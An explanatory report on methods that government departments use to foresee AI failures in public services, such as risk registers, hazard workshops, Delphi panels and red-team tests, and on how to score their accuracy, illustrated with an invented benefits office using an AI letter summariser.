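# Asking government departments to foresee AI failures: how well the methods work

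## What are departments asked to foresee, and by what methods?

In a foresight exercise on artificial intelligence (AI), government officials set out in advance how an AI system could go wrong in a public service. The officials run benefits offices, hospitals, police forces or water supplies, and few have any training in AI. A department may hold an exercise because it is about to buy a tool, because the centre of government demands a risk assessment (as the US government has for each sector of critical infrastructure), or because planners want to test a policy against several possible futures. The usual formats are the risk register, the hazard-analysis workshop, the Delphi panel, the scenario workshop and the red-team exercise. All of them are older than the AI systems they are now applied to. The US military wrote down a hazard-analysis procedure in the late 1940s; the RAND Corporation,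 an American think tank, devised Delphi in the 1950s; and departments had long kept risk registers for floods and late IT projects.

The formats all use structured elicitation, which means drawing out people's judgements by a fixed procedure instead of open discussion. Participants answer set questions in a set order, and the organiser decides beforehand how to combine the answers. Most organisers are looking for failure modes, which are specific ways in which a system, or people's use of it, can go wrong. "The AI leaves a hospital admission out of its summary of a claimant's letter" is a useful failure mode because staff can look for it and count it, while "The AI may be inaccurate" is too vague to be much use.

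### What domain officials know

A domain official is a public servant who knows a service well but is not an AI specialist, such as a benefits team leader or a custody sergeant. Domain officials know roughly how many cases arrive in a week and how many a colleague can clear before the quality drops. They know which clients will call when a payment stops and which will say nothing and go without food. They also know the law on deadlines and appeals, at least the parts that come up, and the workarounds their office uses. The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from the UK's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes government data as often incomplete and hard to share, with manual workarounds still common. A developer who works only from the official process chart may therefore design a system that doesn't fit how the office works.

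A language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, writes equally fluent prose whether it is right or wrong, so readers get none of the usual signs of careless work. Few people in a department can explain this. An interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in UK public services, cited official figures showing that 2% of staff in local public bodies have a digital, data or technology background, against 6% across the whole public sector. In 2024 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most benefits, told Parliament that it did not yet train its staff to use or assess AI decisions, because AI did not replace their judgement.

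Officials without AI training may still use AI at work. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries. About 74% had used AI at work, and more than half said they lacked guidance. Only 8% of the British respondents knew of the generative AI framework that their own government had published 14 months earlier. The true share may be even lower, since 9% of the American respondents also claimed to know of the British framework. The respondents came from an online panel and were probably keener on technology than most public servants, so the true share of AI users was likely lower at the time. Still, many domain officials now come to workshops with some experience of chatbots but little knowledge of the rules on using them.

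That kind of experience teaches people about some failures better than others. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 American adults short scenarios about a fictional chatbot and asked roughly half of the participants what could go wrong. Around 27% of the answers described made-up content and 28% described poor or unsatisfactory output. Hardly anyone mentioned how developers collect their data, or that developers may not disclose what a model cannot do. The participants were members of the public, 93% of whom used generative AI. Officials might well do better in their own areas of work, but running a benefits office doesn't teach a person where a supplier got its training data.

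Knowledge of one system also does not carry over safely to the next. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, which reads claimants' post, labels documents using BART, a model that Facebook's researchers published in 2019. An official who had learned all the scanner's quirks would still know little about a newer model that writes whole summaries. A supplier can also replace the model inside a product without changing what the caseworker sees on screen. People who do not follow the field cannot easily tell which of last year's failures no longer occur and which new ones have appeared.

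### Why governments ask them anyway

UK departments are asked to foresee AI failures partly because, as the National Audit Office (NAO) points out, each is responsible for its own AI and for the checks on it. The NAO also points out that non-specialist leaders usually make the decisions on funding, scope and procurement. Specialists are too scarce for a department to send one to every office.

The better reason is that much of the harm depends on the setting. In *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, examined 200 government uses of AI in 11 functions, from tax administration to justice. All of them could pose some kind of risk, and the main drivers of risk differed between functions. The sample was not representative, but a wider one would probably show differences too. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested generative AI in a working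 benefits agency for *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* and also concluded that evaluation has to fit its context.

DWP's post-reading tool is a small example of what specialists need from a department. Most of its developers came from the consultancy Accenture. To build a scanner that could spot a letter from somebody in danger, they needed examples of such letters, which they could not have produced through skill with models alone. They got dummy letters from the DWP team that deals with vulnerable claimants.

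Governments generally want departments to foresee AI failures with help from specialists. In its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), the UK government puts "business domain experts" on a team with data scientists, lawyers and security staff. In a small office, the team may consist of whoever is available.

### An invented benefits office

The rest is easier to follow with a case, and this one is invented. A benefits office has forty caseworkers. Claimants write in about illness, rent, changes of address and decisions they think are wrong. The office buys an AI system that reads each letter and puts a five-line summary at the top of the case file, with the scanned original one click away. (The real DWP scanner does something more modest. It reads about 25,000 documents a day, sorts them by theme and flags people who may need urgent help, and it does not summarise.)

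Four things go wrong.

A system that summarises letters could omit a medical fact. For example, a woman might write three pages about rent arrears and mention in one line that she has started dialysis, and the summary might cover only the rent. Campaigners object to a Home Office tool that summarises asylum interviews for caseworkers because any summary leaves things out. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) reports that 9% of the tool's summaries were seriously flawed.

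The summary also contains an invented date. A man writes that he left his job "just after Easter", the summary gives 14 April, and the caseworker applies a one-month time limit to that date.

The system writes worse summaries of letters with poor spelling or grammar, which is easy to miss because it does well on average. The claimants who write those letters are also less likely to notice a mistake or to challenge it successfully.

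Finally, the staff stop reading the originals. This failure comes from how staff use the model, so it can happen even if the model never gets worse. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Karl Hopkins draws on 17 years in policing, safeguarding and similar work to argue that once a summary is on file, the next reviewer tends to start from it instead of the source. That is one practitioner's observation, not a measurement, but it is plausible. In the invented office it makes the other failures worse, because staff could only catch them by checking the original letter.

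These failures show up in different ways. Anyone who reads the letter beside its summary can catch the missing dialysis or the made-up date. The trouble with poor English appears only when somebody compares a few hundred letters by group. The habit of not clicking through builds up over months, and the workshop participants are the ones who develop it.

### Listing, judging and preparing

Organisers often ask the same people, in one afternoon, what could go wrong, how likely and how bad each problem is, and what the office will do about it. The UK government's toolkit separates these tasks, but one spreadsheet row can hold all three, and a team filling it in from left to right may not notice when it moves from one task to the next.

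Listing possible failures takes imagination and close knowledge of the service. A caseworker who has seen claimants leave bad news until page three can think of the dialysis letter without knowing anything about language models.

Judging is harder, and it involves both how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. The caseworker knows better than any engineer how bad it is to lose a medical fact, since she has seen what follows when evidence of illness goes missing. But she has no basis for estimating how often a summary will leave out a medical fact that was in the letter until someone has checked a decent number of summaries. An AI specialist who has never seen the letters is not much better off.

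To prepare a response, an office needs different knowledge, such as who may switch the tool off, how to find every claimant it affected, and how quickly the office can pay money back. It can do much of this preparation without a good estimate of how likely a failure is, and one plan can serve several failures. For example, an office that can retrieve last month's letters and have people reread them is partly prepared for both the missing fact and the invented date.

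A person can be good at naming possible failures and bad at judging how likely they are, or the reverse, so the two tasks can give different results. The participants whom Li and colleagues surveyed named bad output most often, but they rated failures of use, such as students passing off AI essays as their own, as more likely. The researchers suspect that their design explains part of the gap, because most scenarios cast the participant as the user, and people do not readily think of themselves as the problem. The same would apply to a caseworker who has stopped opening the original documents.

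Official records can also blur these tasks. In the published record for its post-reading tool, DWP reports that it identified no "key risk" at any stage of development or live use. A reader cannot tell whether the reviewers thought of no risks, or considered that the tool might miss a letter from a suicidal claimant and judged this unlikely or already under control.

The three also need different checks afterwards. An auditor can compare a list with the failures that occurred, and can grade stated probabilities with scoring rules, formulas that compare a forecast with the outcome. A rehearsal or a real incident tests a response plan.

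### What each method would ask of the caseworkers

A risk register is a list of possible harms, each with an owner, a likelihood, an impact and a planned action. The office manager and a few caseworkers would write "summary omits medical evidence", assign it an owner, and rate its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 3 multiplied by an impact of 5 gives a likelihood-impact score of 15, which determines how high the item ranks and how soon someone looks at it.

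In a hazard-analysis workshop, staff would go through the handling of a letter step by step, from the post room to the decision, and ask at each step what could fail, why, and with what effect. Hospitals use a version called failure modes and effects analysis. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Failure modes and effects analysis*, from the health service of New South Wales, recommends involving frontline staff and people from every part of the process. Public Health Wales' *Failure modes and effects analysis toolkit* tells teams to map the process as they carry it out, not as they should, so if caseworkers skip the original letter on busy days, the map should show it. Teams using the Welsh toolkit would also rate how likely staff are to detect each failure, which matters a great deal for omissions and is missing from a plain likelihood-impact score. A pre-mortem is quicker. Staff assume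 that the summary tool has already failed badly, and each of them explains why.

A Delphi panel collects anonymous judgements in rounds, with feedback on the group's answers in between. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK's Government Office for Science, suggests 12 to 16 people and adds that an "expert" may be someone who would not call themselves one. To foresee how an AI tool could fail, caseworkers from several offices would each send in about ten possible failures, pick the ten most important from the pooled list, and then score the leading ones out of ten. Anonymity lets a junior caseworker admit that she no longer opens the letters. Unlike some other Delphi panels, this version asks for importance and, optionally, urgency, but not for probabilities that could be checked later.

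A scenario workshop tests plans against several contrasting futures. The organisers would choose two large uncertainties, such as how much casework AI handles in ten years and whether claimants trust the office, and cross them to make four futures. The staff would describe life in each future and ask whether the rules on summaries still work there. GO-Science stresses that scenarios are not predictions, and usually sets them 10 to 20 years ahead, so they are not designed to foresee errors like an invented date in next week's post. A tabletop exercise is much closer to the office's daily business. Officials act out their response to an unfolding incident, such as a newspaper report that a claimant on dialysis lost her payments, and find out who has the authority to suspend the tool.

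In a red-team exercise, people deliberately try to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. UNESCO (2025), in a playbook written with Humane Intelligence, presents it as a way of testing AI that is open to people without technical training. The caseworkers would write awkward letters and read the system's summaries of them. One letter might mention the illness only in the last line, another might give two dates that contradict each other, and a pair might state the same facts in fluent and in broken English. The caseworkers would need a working copy of the system and some hours away from their cases. They would see real summaries, whereas with only a register or a Delphi panel they would have to imagine them.

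## How can the accuracy of a foresight exercise be measured?

A register, a hazard analysis or a Delphi panel gives the benefits office a list of possible failures, often with their likelihoods. A year later, someone can compare the list and the likelihoods with what happened, using a separate measure for each.

Either measure works only if the office saves a dated copy of the list before the tool goes live. Managers add rows to registers all year, and without that copy, a row added after the first complaint would look like a prediction.

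### Scoring a list

Suppose the caseworkers list 20 failure modes before launch. Over the following year 10 failure modes occur, and the caseworkers had listed 6 of them. Recall is the share of actual failure modes that people had listed in advance, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of listed failure modes that occurred, here 6 out of 20, or 30%.

Neither recall nor precision means much alone. A second team that lists 100 failures and catches 8 of the 10 has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Whether that is better than the first team's result depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Listing a failure that never happens wastes a few minutes, while missing one that does may leave a claimant without her income, so an office should accept fairly low precision. But someone has to be responsible for each of the 100 entries, and people stop reading the register if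 it gets too long.

Counting kinds of failure also gives each kind the same weight, however common or harmful it is. If the office found 200 faulty summaries in the year and 150 were of the six kinds it had listed, recall would be 75% by cases, compared with 60% by kinds. But if one of the four unlisted kinds had cut off payments to people on dialysis, most people would say the exercise had gone badly whichever figure they saw. It helps to name the missed kinds beside the percentage.

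Recall of about 60% is not unusual. Two hospital studies, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* and *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, compared staff's lists of possible failures with incident reports, and their figures work out at 59% and 66%. A useful comparison for AI comes from companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which must tell investors about their material risks and are legally liable for misstatements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 incidents in which an AI system had caused harm and found that in 45% of them, the company that supplied or used the system had already disclosed that type of risk.

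Disclosure rates varied widely around the average. Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand for 62% of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, but for only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies that supplied the AI had done so for 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only used someone else's system, as an office does when it buys a summary tool. These filings are only a rough proxy for a foresight exercise. A company may leave out a harm it foresaw because the harm would cost investors nothing, so a department's recall could be much higher or lower than 45%.

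### Scoring probabilities

If the list includes percentages, an auditor can also check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the office is well calibrated, about one in ten of the failures it gave a 10% chance should occur. An auditor can learn almost nothing about calibration from a single forecast, because an event with a 10% chance does sometimes happen.

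*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a survey in which officials were badly calibrated. Four military education programmes gave the survey to 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. The officials answered quickly, and most questions were about present facts, so the results measure intuition rather than the product of a careful workshop. The officials were even more overconfident on the smaller set of questions about the future.

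The Brier score sums up a set of forecasts in one number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing about weather forecasts. In the version now in common use, which University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, an event that happens counts as 1 and an event that does not counts as 0. The scorer takes the gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, squares it, and averages over all the forecasts:

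Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If a caseworker gave a 10% chance that a medical fact would be missing, and it was, she scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A colleague who said 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the fact had not been missing, she would have scored 0.01 and he would have scored 0.36.

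The Brier score, where lower is better, gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. If the true probability of an event is *p*, a forecaster who states *f* has an expected score of (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero only when *f* = *p*, so her best strategy is to state the probability she believes. The second term comes from chance in the outcome, and she cannot reduce it.

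Someone who gives every statement a 50% chance of being true scores 0.25, which is a useful benchmark. The officials in the survey averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. The statements they rated likelier were true more often, but the officials were too confident in their answers. Some of them spent two minutes at the start reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. This group averaged 0.274, which was better than the average of 0.291 for the rest but still worse than 0.25.

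The 50% benchmark is far too easy to beat when failures are rare. If only 1 in 100 of the listed failures happens, a person who knows nothing about them can score 0.01 on average by saying 0% every time. The fair comparison is with someone who gives the usual failure rate for every entry.

Most risk registers can't be scored for accuracy. A likelihood of 3 out of 5 is not a probability until the office states what range a 3 covers. Words are no better. Statements that officials in the survey called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Each entry also needs a rate and a date. In an office that receives thousands of letters, "the summary omits a medical fact" will almost surely come true at least once. An auditor can score "By 31 December, more than 1 in 200 of the summaries we check will omit a medical fact."

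### Estimating what everyone missed

The office need not wait a year to learn something about its gaps. It can ask two groups to write their lists separately and look at the overlap. Say that one group lists 12 failures, the other lists 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second group has named 4 of the first group's 12, which is a third. If it finds a third of everything, its 10 entries are a third of the total, so the total is about 30. In general:

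Estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ number in common = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Between them the groups have named 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different failures, which leaves about 12 that nobody has named.

Biologists use this method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. Software engineers borrowed it to decide whether a document needs another inspection. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested it on requirements documents with a known number of defects, such as 29 in the document for a cash machine. NASA professionals inspected the documents individually, and the researchers combined their findings to simulate teams of different sizes. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method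 was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the best versions, which allowed for some defects being easier to find than others, had a median error between 5% and 16%. So a department that wants a decent estimate should collect four or five separate lists, and treat the 30 from two groups as a rough guess.

With numbers this small, a judgement about wording can change the estimate considerably. If the organiser decides that one of the four shared entries is not the same failure, the estimate rises from 30 to 40.

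The basic formula also assumes that the second group is no more likely to think of a failure the first group named than of any other failure. Two groups of caseworkers from the same office will break that assumption, because both will think of the obvious failures. If they had shared 6 entries instead of 4, the estimate would have been 20 failures, and the office would have believed it had found 16 of them. Failures that neither group could think of do not affect the overlap. For example, the supplier might replace the model overnight, and caseworkers who have never heard of this happening won't list it. If there are 15 such failures on top of the estimated 30, the office has found 40% of the total instead of 60%.

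*Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) proposes a correction based on how strongly the inspectors' findings are correlated. No correction can recover failures that no one in the group can see, so the office needs different people, such as a welfare adviser or an engineer, to find them. When groups have entirely different knowledge, their findings overlap very little and the estimate comes out too high instead of too low.

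The software defects in the NASA exercise were real, whereas some of the failures that caseworkers imagine in a workshop will never happen. The 30 is therefore an estimate of how many failures people like these could name, not how many will occur.

### What distorts the scores

The better an office responds to warnings, the less accurate its foresight appears, because the failures it prevents are counted as false alarms. Suppose the caseworkers list the missing medical fact, and the manager responds by having somebody read every original letter that mentions a hospital. The omissions stop doing harm and nothing reaches the complaints log, so the entry is counted as a false alarm. In the example of 20 listed failures, 14 did not occur. If 4 of those would have occurred had nobody acted, there would have been 14 kinds of failure in total, and the caseworkers had foreseen 10 of them. The true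 recall is therefore 71% instead of 60%, and the true precision is 50% instead of 30%.

Part of the remedy is to count the errors that the safeguard catches. If the person reading the hospital letters corrects 40 summaries, the failure that the caseworkers predicted happened 40 times. Apolitical's *Learning before harm* argues for recording such near misses in government, and suggests that reviewers look at which safeguards worked, which failed, and whether staff felt free to speak up. The office can also separately score the entries that nobody acted on, although those will tend to be the ones that looked least serious. If the supplier fixes the fault before launch, there is nothing to count, and the only evidence would be a comparison with an office that still runs the old version.

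Vague entries distort the score in the other direction because they match almost anything. "The AI may be inaccurate" would cover both the missing dialysis and the invented date. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the same company filings against narrower and broader categories of harm. With 24 types of harm, companies had failed to disclose the type of risk, before or after the event, in 50% of incidents. The figure fell to 42% with seven broad categories, and to 26% when any mention of any AI harm counted as a match. Even under the strict rule, almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

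By that standard, a department could copy all 24 headings into its register and score 100% without thinking about its own service. Whoever writes an entry should therefore also write down what would count as that failure happening, and someone who did not write the list should match the entries to actual failures. Comparing the workshop's recall with that of a standard checklist is also useful, because a checklist takes almost no resources.

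Some failures are too rare for forecasts of them to be scored. Suppose the office puts the chance that the tool will wrongly stop payments to hundreds of people at 2% a year, when the true chance is 5%. Thirty years without such an event would not expose the mistake, because the chance of that is 55% if the true figure is 2% and still 21% if it is 5%. No AI product stays the same for that long anyway. Pooling the records of many offices helps, and so does counting near misses. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, radiotherapy staff kept an incident log alongside their hazard analysis and collected 304 reports between September 2022 and mid-December 2023. Only 6 were adverse events, which is too few to test a list of predicted failures. Another 32 were near misses, and 37 of these 38 reports were relevant to the hazard analysis.

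### Which failures anyone writes down

Measuring recall requires a count of the failures that occurred, which is usually the least reliable part of the calculation. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six steps between a harm and a public database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record on. The database must then pick up the report, and the harm must fit its definition of an incident. If half of the harms that reached each step passed it, only 1 in 64 would reach the database.

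The claimant whose dialysis was left out of the summary would probably not trace the error to AI, because she has no reason to know that software summarised her letter. She knows that her payment is too low, so she appeals. When the appeal succeeds, the office records it as an ordinary overturned decision.

In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to send in news stories and other reports, held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news coverage, held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. The OECD's software groups stories within a four-day window, so one long-running scandal may appear as several incidents. Both collections lean towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving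 children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. Summaries that are slightly worse for people with poor English are also a slow harm.

These databases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Raaj and McGregor (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that this would require data on how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents they report. The databases are better for checking whether a list of possible failures is broad enough. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), researchers asked software developers which AI failures worried them, then sorted 874 recorded incidents under those headings to find mismatches. A department could sort incidents under the headings in its own register to see whether its staff had overlooked something that had already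 happened elsewhere.

Legal duties to report incidents add little so far. The EU's AI Act requires firms and public bodies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems to the authorities, but nobody has to publish the reports. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists incident reporting among the high-risk duties, and the text that the European Parliament (2026) adopted in June postpones those duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Mengesha and colleagues found that, outside the EU, only California and New York had passed laws requiring AI incident reports as of May 2026, and those laws cover only a few leading developers.

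In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government to set up a system for reporting incidents in its own use of AI, calling this "low-hanging fruit". Open Rights Group's *AI and the UK Public Sector* (2026) still listed mandatory incident reporting among its proposed reforms. Individual departments may have their own arrangements. The environment department, Defra, has a page called *Report an AI incident*, which sensibly tells staff to report first and investigate afterwards. But most of its examples concern staff who put data into the wrong tool, so a caseworker who finds a misleading summary might not think the page applies to her.

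The UK government's transparency records have become more complete, but they mainly describe tools. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 published records as of May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 by April 2026. By the end of 2025, departments had met a commitment to publish a record for every in-scope tool they had identified as of March that year, although the commitment did not cover the public bodies attached to them. The records explain what a tool does and how it affects decisions. They can also state the risks that officials saw, although DWP's record for the tool it uses to read post names none. Records that do name risks could be a source of dated forecasts, but someone would still have to find out what later went wrong. The government's March 2026 review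 of the records looked at how well they increased public understanding and trust, according to Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*.

Other governments have gaps even in their lists of AI tools. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 126 uses of AI at the federal tax agency in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65 of them too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it. The US Small Business Administration published none of the AI inventories required of it from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. In Australia, most agencies have had to publish an AI transparency statement since February 2025, but researchers found many of the statements hard to locate or uninformative, according to ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

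There are many complaints and appeals, but they come from people who noticed a mistake and felt able to challenge it, and they seldom identify software as the cause. Public inquiries trace causes in great detail, but they come years late and cover only the worst cases. One example is the inquiry into Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised false debts against benefit claimants.

A sample audit is the best record of failures a department can make for itself. Staff who compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with the original letters can find errors that no claimant noticed. If all 300 are sound, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Staff should not have the register in front of them as they read, or they will mostly find the failures already on it.

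### When the exercise was never a prediction

People who run scenario workshops may object that measures of accuracy don't apply to their work. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for instance, presents five futures that are explicitly not predictions and gives them no likelihoods. The reasonable worst case in UK national risk assessment is likewise the worst plausible version of a risk, not the expected one. On this view the test is whether the exercise was useful. An office that has rehearsed losing its summary tool for a week to a cyberattack is better prepared when the supplier goes bankrupt, even though nobody foresaw the bankruptcy.

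A scenario should not be marked wrong because it did not come true. But whether an exercise was useful is still a question of fact, and organisers rarely collect the evidence needed to answer it. Reports that many departments have used a set of scenarios show demand for them, not that they were useful. *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Think Digital Partners, 2026) reports a similar point about AI governance in general. The Institute, a British research body, wants governments to ask whether their arrangements reduce harm and improve accountability, and not to treat the existence of those arrangements as proof that they do.

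An evaluator of a workshop would want the office's plans from the day before and the month after, with a note of what changed and why. These would show whether the workshop changed the plan, but not whether the new plan was better. To test that, a government could choose 20 of 40 benefits offices at random to hold the workshop, while the other 20 spent the same time on ordinary planning. A year later, all 40 would face the same surprise exercise, in which the supplier sends out a faulty update. The evaluator would time how long each office took to suspend the tool and count how many affected claimants it identified. Asking participants whether they found the day valuable is much cheaper, but people often enjoy a day away from their cases even if they learn nothing.

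Accuracy matters a little for scenarios too, because a set of them is supposed to span the plausible range. If events fall outside all of them, the range was too narrow. Official worst cases can be checked together, across many risks and many years. Events should only occasionally turn out worse than the official worst case, and if they do so half the time, the planners have been too optimistic about what is plausible.

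## How well do risk registers and questionnaires capture AI risks?

A department that wants to list the ways an AI tool could fail usually starts with a form, because one already exists and central government asks for it. Forms leave a written record, so officials and auditors have published a fair amount about them. Most of this work covers what people wrote and whether they completed the form. There is little evidence on whether their answers were right, and the best of it comes from a pandemic.

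### The questions in the UK toolkit

In September 2026 the UK government published its AI Risk Management Toolkit, which has a list of questions, a scoring guide, a workbook for recording risks and a dashboard for monitoring them. The questions cover nine categories: finance, legal compliance, transparency, fairness, accountability, contestability (whether people can challenge a result), technical robustness, security, and harm to people or the environment. Teams are meant to list as many scenarios as they can, however unlikely, and return to the list when, for example, the underlying model changes.

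The invented benefits office gives a rough idea of how well the questions would uncover failures. They would work best on the failure that caseworkers find hardest to see, which is that the model summarises letters in poor English less well. In the fairness category, a team has to say whether it measures differences in results between groups, and what it will do if the model serves one group worse. An office that answered these questions seriously would find the problem.

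The missing dialysis and the invented date belong under technical robustness, where the closest question is whether the system performs as intended in less than ideal conditions and with unexpected data. A team could answer yes in good faith without thinking of a claimant who doesn't mention her bad news until page three, and a caseworker would have to come up with that example herself.

The question closest to the risk that staff stop reading the originals is whether the person who checks the system's output has the expertise and information to do it well. The caseworkers have both, but they are short of time, and after six months of decent summaries they see no reason to open the originals.

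Many of the questions are about arrangements, such as whether the department has named somebody who is accountable, whether it has an incident response plan, and who looks after the data. A department with good answers will cope better when something breaks, but a team can answer all these questions without having listed any risks in its register.

Once a team has identified a risk, it must estimate how likely it is, and the government admits that there is little history to go on for AI. It suggests four sources: past data on the service, tests of the model, expert judgement, and trials early in the project. It lists AI specialists, data scientists, risk managers and lawyers as the experts, but not people who know the service, although the same guidance puts them on the team. Leaving them out makes sense when estimating how often a model drops facts, which caseworkers can't guess, but they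 are the people to ask how likely a busy office is to stop checking the model's output.

The team then turns both estimates into levels from 1 to 5. The government offers several measures of impact, and this table uses financial loss to the department.

| Level | Likelihood | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% | under £10,000 |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 |
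| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | over 80% | over £1 million |

The guidance gives no time period for the percentages, so two careful teams could score the same risk 5 and 1 if one considered the whole year and the other the next ten minutes.

### Why multiplied scores mislead

The risk score is the likelihood level times the impact level. Suppose the office's register has four entries, each with an invented chance of happening within a year and an invented cost. The expected loss for each entry is its chance multiplied by its cost, which is the average loss the office would have if the year were repeated many times.

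| Risk | Chance | Cost | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update corrupts thousands of decisions | 4% | £10 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | £400,000 |
| Invented dates force the office to reopen cases | 25% | £150,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | £37,500 |
| Staff work overtime to correct poor summaries | 45% | £30,000 | 3 × 2 = 6 | £13,500 |
| The office has to reprint a batch of letters | 90% | £5,000 | 5 × 1 = 5 | £4,500 |

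The invented dates score highest, followed by the overtime. The faulty update ties for last place with the reprinting, although its expected loss is 89 times as large. Even if the update failure cost £1 million, where the top level starts, instead of £10 million, its expected loss would be £40,000, still the largest of the four.

The levels are ranks, so multiplying them doesn't multiply the likelihoods and sums of money they stand for. Each step up the impact scale means roughly four or five times as much money. Level 5 starts at a hundred times the ceiling of level 1, but its impact rating is only four points higher. If every step on both scales meant five times as much, adding the levels would put the risks in the right order. The update would score 1 + 5 = 6 and the overtime 3 + 2 = 5, whereas multiplying gives 5 and 6. Adding wouldn't fully fix the toolkit's scores, because its likelihood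 levels don't rise by a fixed multiple.

Level 1 for likelihood also covers everything below 5%, so a one-in-a-million event gets the same rating as a one-in-25 event. Near the boundaries between levels, small changes in likelihood affect the score too much. If the chance of the faulty update rises from 4% to 6%, its score doubles from 5 to 10, but the score of the invented dates stays at 9 whether the chance is 21% or 49%. An official who doesn't want to escalate a risk could therefore keep its score down by arguing that its chance is 4% rather than 6%.

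Money isn't the main thing a benefits office can lose, and the government's other measures of impact have a different problem. A delay of more than 24 hours in access to a service counts as level 5, catastrophic, and so does a rise of more than 8% in complaints. The table of impact levels has no line for illness, injury or death, although one of the nine categories of questions is about people's physical and mental well-being. If the woman on dialysis lost her payments, the office would rate the impact at 5 because the money was over a day late. It would give the same rating if a man's small back payment arrived two days late.

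When a risk could have several effects, the government lets a team weight their impact scores or use the highest one. Using the highest would give most risks in a benefits office a 5 for impact, because most mistakes there delay somebody's money by more than a day. Likelihood, the score the office knows least about, would then be the only thing deciding how those risks rank.

Risk register scores give a manager with 60 entries a place to start, and they separate risks that are both likely and serious from those that are neither. They go wrong when comparing rare disasters with frequent nuisances. This matters for AI because one faulty model can make the same mistake in every case file at once, whereas different caseworkers tend to make different mistakes.

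An easy way to improve a risk register is to include numerical estimates. A team that can choose a band can usually give a percentage, or a range such as 1% to 5% if a single figure looks too confident. If the register lists a likelihood of 4% and a cost of £10 million, a manager can work out the expected loss, and an auditor can later score the forecast.

### More than 100 risks for one government chatbot

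General questions work better when a team already knows how people use the tool. The fullest published example from the UK is Assist, a generative AI tool that the Cabinet Office built for government communications staff and began to pilot in November 2023. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (Government Communications, 2025) describes how the Assist team looked for "hidden" risks, which come from people's ordinary decisions about a tool. In one illustration, an analyst in a hurry checks an AI summary only for obvious errors before pasting it into a briefing, and colleagues start citing it before anyone finds out that it is wrong.

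The team surveyed and interviewed users, held workshops with colleagues, and read random samples of anonymised early prompts. Many early users were summarising documents and drafting communications plans, so the team could examine how well Assist did those tasks and what would happen if far more people relied on it for them. The team sorted the risks into six categories: poor outputs that nobody checks, use of the tool for the wrong job, staff feelings about AI, disruption to ways of working, ethics, and too much reliance on technology.

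The prompt questions under these headings are closer to daily work than those in the 2026 toolkit. One is whether time pressure is likely to stop people checking outputs. A benefits manager who reads that will think of busy times such as Friday afternoon, and could then easily foresee the caseworkers no longer opening the letters.

The two documents also differ on remedies. The 2026 toolkit's suggested treatments for poor accuracy include telling users that they rely on the output at their own risk and must verify it. Government Communications had warned a year earlier that such disclaimers are unlikely to work alone, partly because few people read them.

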